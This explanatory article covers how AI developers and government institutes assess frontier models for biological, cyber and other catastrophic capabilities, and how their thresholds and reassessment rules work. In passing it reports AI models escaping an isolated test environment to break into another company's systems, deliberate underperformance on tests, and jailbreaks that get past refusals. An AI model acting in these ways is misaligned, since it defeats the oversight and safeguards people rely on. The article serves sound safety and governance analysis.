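# Regular dangerous-capability assessments by AI developers and testing by government institutes

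## What is a dangerous-capability assessment?

A dangerous-capability assessment is a study of whether an AI model could help cause severe and widespread harm, and how likely that harm is once people can use the model. Such harms include an epidemic started on purpose, a chemical attack and a cyberattack on a power grid. Companies that build the most capable models run these assessments before they release a model and at intervals afterwards, and independent groups and government institutes also run some. The results affect whether a company releases a model, who may use it and what protections surround it.

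The assessments cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines these loosely as models that roughly match or beat the most capable existing ones and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Legislators need a more precise definition. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, counts a model as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations.

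The number of operations used to train a model is easier to define than the model's ability, but measures it poorly. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Read literally, the California definition misses some of the models it was written for. Anthropic now suggests a threshold of 10^25.

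### From a test score to a risk

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could contribute to severe and widespread harm. The threshold for "severe" is a matter of convention, and conventions differ widely. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave the example of thousands of deaths in a disaster that the model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

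A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. In one such evaluation, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. One widely used test of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods and the diagnosis of failed experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score on it is evidence of knowledge that matters for risk "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

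Judging risk also requires knowing who might use the model and what that person already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are resources such as money, training, equipment and materials. The actor may already have some of them, and the model supplies some of the missing ones, such as good virology advice. A novice without a laboratory would still lack most of what is needed after getting that advice, while a trained person with a bench and supplies may have lacked only the advice.

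Evaluators then compare how far a person gets with the model and with other available tools, such as a search engine. They call the model's added benefit uplift. If a textbook already contains the answer, a model that repeats it adds little. California's legislators reasoned the same way when they amended the bill. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and exempted risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form.

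The evidence so far suggests that models can help people plan laboratory work without helping them complete it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A workable plan is a real gain, but producing a virus takes several more steps. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

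Researchers disagree about how much reassurance those remaining steps should provide. Many assessments treat tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually acquire only through lab work, as a barrier that a chatbot cannot remove. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses. A single case cannot show how often amateurs succeed, but it is evidence against assuming that a lack of lab skills will always stop them.

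### Two questions, two answers

Assessors need to determine what a model can do and whether harm is likely, given the model's safeguards and users. Capability evaluations address the first question. The second requires a risk assessment, which judges how likely and how severe harm is, all things considered. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a capability from being misused, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who has access.

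Two products that Anthropic released in September 2026 illustrate the difference between a model's capabilities and the risk it poses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is open only to members of trusted-access programs, and its safeguards permit work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Because the underlying ability is identical, a test of that ability cannot distinguish the two products. Their risks differ, but it isn't obvious which is riskier, since Fable 5.1 has tighter safeguards and Mythos 5.1 has a more restricted set of users.

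A high score on a capability test does not show whether a model's safeguards would prevent misuse. A model that refuses all dangerous virology requests may still be able to answer them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their safeguards are easier to remove and the developer cannot recall a model after release.

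A low score does not always mean that a model lacks a capability, either. Developers' safety arguments often assume that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that this depends on assumptions about how well capabilities can be measured. It depends in particular on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, because a strong model tested with little effort can get the same score as a weak one tested carefully.

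Sometimes tests do not clearly show whether a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer has to decide what protections to use anyway. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic had set a capability threshold for weapons assistance, a level of ability at which stronger protections become necessary. Its tests did not show definitively that the model had reached the threshold, but the company could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger protections.

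All of this concerns people misusing a model, but Shevlane and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model might use its abilities to cause harm without anyone asking it to. They called tests for this alignment evaluations. Their cautious rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as its developers intended.

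### Why one test is not enough

A model's abilities emerge during training rather than being added one by one, and some of them surprise its developers. In a document for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new car model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. People may also discover new abilities after a model is finished. GPT-3 had been available for many months when researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

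The same model can also do more when it is given more computing power. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured this for hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability*. Its testers varied how many tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each model could use per task. They then estimated the longest task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that each model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

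An assessment done only once can therefore become outdated. The price of a token keeps falling, so a budget that was unusually large on release day may be ordinary a year later, and the released model becomes more capable in practice without any update. UK AISI found large gains from bigger budgets on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as coding, but every model it tried on a set of health questions stopped improving within the usual budget. For the virology model, extra computing may matter less than better tools or a better-trained successor.

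Training after pretraining also affects what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains why a common measure, pretraining loss, misses this effect. It tracks how well a raw model has learned to compress text, and does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Pretraining loss can help forecast what the finished model will do, but it cannot replace testing that model.

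Safeguards can also change, sometimes by accident. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* that early versions of Claude 4 would help plan terrorist attacks if prompted. Anthropic said it had largely fixed this by restoring a training dataset it had left out by mistake. A risk assessment of an early version would have been wrong about the later one, even if the model's knowledge of weapons had not changed.

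Finally, companies have models well before the public does. A chart that Anthropic published in December 2026 includes three unreleased internal models, the newest of which scores well above the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Developers increasingly use such models to build the next ones. Shevlane and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023, suggesting that even a coding assistant for a company's own engineers might need testing before use, in case it could insert subtle flaws into their code.

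In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An assessment done only at a product launch would come too late for an event like that. California now requires large developers to send its emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

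### Where the idea came from

AI researchers were already testing models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language when Shevlane and colleagues proposed in May 2023 to test them for extreme risks as well. The 21 researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and research institutes. Under their plan, developers would study weaker models for warning signs before starting a large training run, test at regular intervals during the run, test again before release, and keep testing afterwards as users found new applications and the developer made updates. Worrying results could delay a training run or stop a release.

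Before GPT-4 and Claude were released more widely, ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had already tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves without human help. The authors called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in the results could lead companies to release risky models.

The paper did not commit anyone to acting on a result. The Alignment Research Center supplied a format for such a commitment, the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer states what level of capability its current protections can handle and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* takes this definition from METR, the independent organisation that ARC Evals became. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness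 Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a framework of this kind.

### What gets tested, and by whom

The 2023 paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them deception, political strategy and long-term planning. Companies have settled on a shorter list: biological and chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, meaning a model's ability to do the work of building better models. Developers do not give all of these equal weight. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks on a secondary list for further research and removed persuasion from the framework. If a framework omits an ability, the company may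 still handle it elsewhere.

Developers do most of the testing. Their staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than anyone outside, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it. The public usually learns the results from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. For instance, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (June 2026) gave selected scores and referred readers to the system card for the rest. A system card can also serve as the transparency report that California law requires, provided it contains the required information.

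Developers control what outside evaluators, whether hired or independent, can see and publish. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want to start earlier, while a model is still in training.

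Governments are the third kind of tester. UK AISI, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Public bodies have an advantage in this work because much of the relevant information about weapons is classified, and a private evaluator may break the law by running or publishing a realistic test.

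## How does a developer turn a feared harm into a test with a threshold?

A developer cannot test by experiment whether its model would help someone start an epidemic. Instead it describes the harm in detail, works back to an ability it can measure, and decides in advance what level of that ability calls for stronger protections. After testing, it has to use the scores to make a decision about release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all follow roughly this sequence, under different names. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons illustrates the steps.

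### Who might do harm, and what stops them now

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm and how. OpenAI writes one for each area of ability that it tracks, and it tracks an area only if the risk meets five criteria. First, there must be a plausible causal route from the model to the harm. Second, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. Third, the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fourth, the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. Fifth, the harm must happen immediately or be impossible to remedy once it has begun.

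Companies can reach different conclusions about the same harm. OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that persuasion did not meet its criteria. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025), although it still labels it exploratory.

In biology, OpenAI worries most that non-state terrorists will attack more often with known biological agents. It focuses on the "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A novice lacks expert knowledge and help when laboratory work goes wrong, and a model might supply both. OpenAI divides the route to an attack into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and looks for ways a model could help at each one.

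Different actors face different obstacles. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, for which it imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programs. This team already has the money and laboratory skills, but it has none of the few hundred or so leading specialists who could design something new. A model that explains standard laboratory methods well could greatly help the novice but be almost useless to the team, so a test built for one of them is a poor measure of how much the model would help the other.

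In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm could follow if a relevant actor got help from the model in a given scenario. It then defines its thresholds as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to open up a path to such harm.

### The thresholds for biology

All three companies have revised their frameworks. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. The company said version 2 was still the foundation of its approach when it published *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document about legal compliance. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

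| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Non-novel weapons: significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Tracked level: help to actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
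| Higher threshold | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the whole process with lab equipment and no human | Novel weapons: a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist, with results on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Critical level: help to actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale |
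| Compared with | The tools of 2021 | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | A world without generative AI |
| Response at the lower threshold | Strong safeguards before release, and security controls during development | Keep or improve the existing "ASL-3" protections | Protections in proportion to the risk |
| Response at the higher threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Extend protections of at least the same strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | A structured safety argument before outside release, and tighter security for the model's weights |

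Google DeepMind and OpenAI define "Critical" differently. Google DeepMind's Critical level covers people with limited resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. A headline that a model "has not reached the critical level" therefore means something quite different depending on the company.

Google DeepMind's two levels differ mainly in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and the company does not explain how it tells them apart. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes this objection in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but welcomes the lower level because it prompts the company to act before a risk becomes severe.

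The fixed 2021 baseline in the comparison row matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with the best one already on the market, every model in a series could add a little help without any of them crossing the threshold. With the fixed baseline, however, a model can cross the threshold even if it offers nothing that a rival's product doesn't already offer.

### Choosing tests and getting the model's best effort

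A computer cannot score "meaningful help to a novice", so testers need stand-ins. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The biology tests measure whether a model can supply critical information across the five stages, including help with failed laboratory processes, and whether it can operate relevant tools itself. The company also commissions slower and more expensive studies, which it calls deep dives, to check whether the automated scores mean what they appear to mean. In these studies, experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, or outsiders may run laboratory trials.

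The warning score has to be somewhat below the real threshold, since a model may improve before the next assessment. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" for this purpose. Anthropic originally specified a buffer between the two equal to a sixfold increase in scale. It dropped the figure in October 2024, after finding that the science of evaluation did not allow confident predictions of how large the buffer should be.

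The next step is elicitation. An attacker will not stop when a model refuses, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, sometimes one made for the purpose. Testers use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If the company plans to release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it should also consider fine-tuning the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get out of the model. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's framework calls for either a method that overcomes this or a deliberately high estimate of the true score.

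Companies do not always manage this. In a review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. But these techniques were among the best known in the field, and a test that omits them is weaker evidence that a model cannot do something.

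Google DeepMind makes an exception for tests of automated AI research. It assumes that nobody outside the company will try harder than its own engineers to speed up AI research with its models, so it can use the pace of its own work as evidence. It cannot do this for biology, because it cannot observe the people it is worried about.

At OpenAI, staff then compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. A score above the warning line does not decide the outcome by itself, because the committee also considers how good the test was and any other evidence it has.

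### How much help, and to how many novices?

OpenAI's definition contains no numbers. It does not specify how many novices would have to succeed, how often, or how much the model would have to contribute to their success. Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Among ten people who try, the expected number of successes would rise by less than one hundredth. Among 10,000 people, it would rise by nine. The help to each person is the same in both cases, but whether it is "meaningful" in the sense that matters depends on how many people try, which the definition does not specify.

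Even if the numbers belong in the individual tests, each with its own warning score, somebody still has to decide that, say, 70% on a set of virology questions corresponds to meaningful help for a novice. The framework does not show how to make that conversion. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains little about the tests, which leaves readers to work out the standard from the system cards, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

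Anthropic has offered a better defence of vagueness, though for its own policy. In 2024 it stopped naming the decisive tests in advance, arguing that a test chosen early may miss a new risk or indicate danger well before there is any. Models change quickly, and a score that looked strict one year could be meaningless the next. This is a good reason not to tie a threshold to one benchmark, but a weaker reason not to state what increase in a novice's chances would count as meaningful, since that figure doesn't depend on how fast benchmarks go out of date. Without such a figure, two careful readers can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is High.

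### Choosing safeguards and deciding on release

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must show that its protections are good enough. OpenAI requires a second report, which lists how the harm could happen, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. To show that safeguards against malicious users are sufficient, the company can argue that these users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. In 2025, OpenAI stopped treating a low score by the protected model on the original capability tests as sufficient evidence, calling that approach flawed, and it now tests each safeguard separately.

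The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. Leadership here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints for the purpose. Leadership also appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can act without waiting for the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must explicitly approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. The GovAI reviewer notes that readers cannot tell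 who could block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Developers again take competitors into account at this stage. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm this, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can likewise count a release as adding little risk if equally capable models with weaker protections are already public. This reasoning is sound for any single release, since an attacker can use the other product, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

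Finally, the developer writes up the assessment. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each area it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise this information. Google DeepMind publishes reports on individual models, and Anthropic now adds a separate document about risk across all its models.

### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

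A developer rules out a capability by showing that a model falls far enough below a threshold that the stronger protections are unnecessary. This is harder than showing that the model has the capability, which takes only one convincing demonstration. The developer must argue that nobody could get the dangerous performance from the model, even with more time and better tools than the testers had.

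In practice, it matters a lot who bears the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the version of its policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary protections only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the next set of safeguards, ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels".

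Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, so it applied ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and guards the model's weights more closely against theft.

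Days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the security half of the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable for novices seeking help with weapons, but the timing shows that a company can change the requirement as well as the model.

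OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in the way the threshold describes.

Precaution was practical in both cases because the safeguards were ready. A classifier would block some legitimate researchers' questions, but the product could still go on sale. Precaution is far more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level, where the prescribed response is to stop development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming model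 Astra.

Anthropic had run into the same difficulty with automated AI research. Its threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that less would depend on whether the model had reached the threshold. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy and removed that threshold.

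### Anthropic's turn from commitments to arguments

Anthropic's earlier policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic would have certain protections in place, and it would pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

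Version 3, introduced in *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is modest, and for biology it mostly keeps the existing ASL-3 protections. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now on the second list, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. A public roadmap sets out further safety goals, and the company will grade its own progress towards them.

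The main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every few months. It must set out the company's evidence about what its models can do, describe its protections, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes eight main claims in its section on misaligned models, meaning models that might pursue harmful aims of their own. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A list of limitations follows, along with Claude's own review of the assessment. A reader who rejects one claim can see what else in the argument depends on it, which is hard to do when a developer states only that a model is below a threshold.

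Anthropic made the change mainly because of a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

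Another reason concerns honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, reports the company's view that the old rules gave it a motive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. When the judgement is as subjective as Anthropic admitted in February, that motive can easily affect the result. Risk Reports let the company admit to a high risk without automatically triggering a pause.

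This also worries its critics. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have credibly signalled that something was wrong. A long document in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but goes ahead anyway will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the Risk Reports. They argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

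Others object to the change itself more than to the new document. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. People dispute how strong those promises were. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version also let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund therefore think the old pledge was always conditional, but add that Anthropic let people believe it was firmer.

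They were rather negative about version 3 at first but became more favourable, because they thought an honest account of a company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. That reasoning holds only if Anthropic really was going to break the promise. Under even a conditional promise, Anthropic had to explain why it was not pausing, and outsiders could point to a definite event. With a Risk Report, outsiders have an argument to dispute, and Anthropic decides what to redact from the document. Outside review is required only in limited circumstances.

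An appendix still contains some conditional promises to pause. Anthropic will delay development if it clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors can make such a case and it cannot match them. Both promises apply only to models that cross its current threshold for automated research, for instance by replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They would not cover a model that became very dangerous in biology before crossing that threshold, which could happen long before.

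The company has since paused without a rule requiring it to. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. The delay was to last six weeks, or longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. So the fear that Anthropic would never pause after dropping the commitment was too pessimistic. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic itself set the standard its classifiers failed to meet. Nobody knows what it would do if the missing safeguards needed two years of work and a competitor was about to release an equally capable model.

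## How often must a developer reassess, and what makes it do so?

Models gain tools, users and computing power after an assessment ends, so a developer needs a rule for when to repeat it. Company safety frameworks usually contain one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks set out how and when developers will assess capabilities. The early rules were numerical, but the leading companies have since replaced them with looser ones. The European Union and three American states have turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties.

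### What can prompt a new assessment

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, lets its engineers use it from February, sells it from June and gives it a web browser in September. In November, somebody uses it in a serious cyberattack. A developer that assesses models only before public release would assess this one once, in the spring, after its staff had already used it for months. A rule tied to first internal use would bring the assessment forward to February. Adding the browser is a material change because it could alter the risk, even without retraining. The attack is an incident that may show the earlier assessment missed something.

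Someone has to notice each of these events and decide that it matters. Two other triggers need less judgement. One is a fixed interval, such as six months, which catches gradual gains from better prompts and software. The other is a set increase in training compute, which catches capability gains during the training run, before anyone has used the model.

### Effective compute and the fourfold rule

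Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, used both an interval and a compute trigger. The company promised to assess its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an older, fixed set of training methods:

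effective compute = operations used × efficiency of the new methods relative to the old ones

Suppose the last model Anthropic assessed took 2 × 10^25 operations, and its successor takes 4 × 10^25 with methods that are 1.5 times as efficient. The successor's effective compute is 6 × 10^25, three times the old figure, so it hasn't reached the fourfold increase that requires a new assessment. If the new methods are twice as efficient, effective compute is 8 × 10^25 and an assessment is due, although the number of operations has only doubled. A fourfold improvement in methods would trigger an assessment with no increase in operations.

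The fourfold threshold made sense alongside Anthropic's original sixfold safety buffer. A model at least sixfold below a dangerous level at one assessment would still be below that level after a fourfold rise, when the next assessment was due. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, which removed most of this justification, but kept the fourfold rule.

In the same revision, Anthropic extended the three-month limit to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. This is a real problem, since a careful study with human participants can easily take longer than three months. But it is a reason to put slow studies on a longer schedule, and Anthropic could have kept the three-month limit for quick automated tests.

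The pace of AI progress determined whether the calendar rule or the compute rule applied first. A footnote in Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which computing and efficiency each triple in a year, raising effective compute ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months (log 4 / log 9 of a year), so the six-month limit comes first. If the rate of progress doubled, which the same footnote treats as an 81-fold rise in a year, the fourfold rise would take less than four months. A compute rule therefore requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, while a calendar rule doesn't. This difference matters more now that developers use their models to build the next ones.

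Other companies chose different thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework required evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, OpenAI's compute trigger would apply after less than four months and Google DeepMind's after almost ten. These differences suggest that nobody knew how much a model could safely improve between tests.

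Effective compute is also hard to measure. A new method might cut the compute needed to reach a given level of coding ability to a quarter without improving the model's ability in biology. In its 2024 version, Anthropic dealt with this by measuring the gain on automated tests in the areas where it saw risk, but outsiders could not check the estimate.

### What the companies promise now

Anthropic removed both triggers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. A new release still comes with a system card but doesn't require a new Risk Report.

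Under the February text, Anthropic had to cover every model that was public on the day it published the report. Since July, each report has had a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. The company said this would make it easier to produce thorough reports without adding very recent changes at short notice. A model first used the day after the coverage date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, because publication could be up to 30 days away and the next report up to six months after that.

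Anthropic has two rules for shortening that wait. When it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already covered. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. The internal rule also covers only misalignment and automated research, so a large jump in a private model's knowledge of biology would not trigger it. This omission is defensible as long as nobody steals the model, because Anthropic's own staff are unlikely to be the people it fears would misuse that knowledge.

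OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no fixed interval for reassessment. It requires an assessment of every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and of AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones used only internally. OpenAI must also reassess a model if a change in how it is offered, such as publishing its weights, means the old report no longer reasonably applies. Minor updates need a new assessment only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, so OpenAI has to notice the gain before the framework requires it to assess the update.

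In 2025, Google DeepMind dropped the numbers that set how often it would reassess its models. In its frameworks from that year, it promised to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", and to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. Without the earlier three-month deadline, outsiders can no longer show that the company is late with an evaluation.

### Late tests and late documents

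Anthropic made the clearest admission of a late assessment in its 2024 review of its own compliance, where it disclosed that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said that the delay had let its teams improve elicitation and that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. A three-day delay hardly matters for safety, and the public would probably never have learned of it if Anthropic had kept quiet. But the company then doubled the interval to six months, so outsiders can now measure it only against a much easier target.

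Other companies published the document late or not at all, and the public could not tell whether the tests were late too. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already run safety tests. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said at the time that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but readers could not see the results.

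Google's and OpenAI's replies relied on the companies' own definitions of a release and a frontier model. California's law now gives definitions. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a widely available product experimental probably would not exempt it, though a company could argue that its first users are evaluators.

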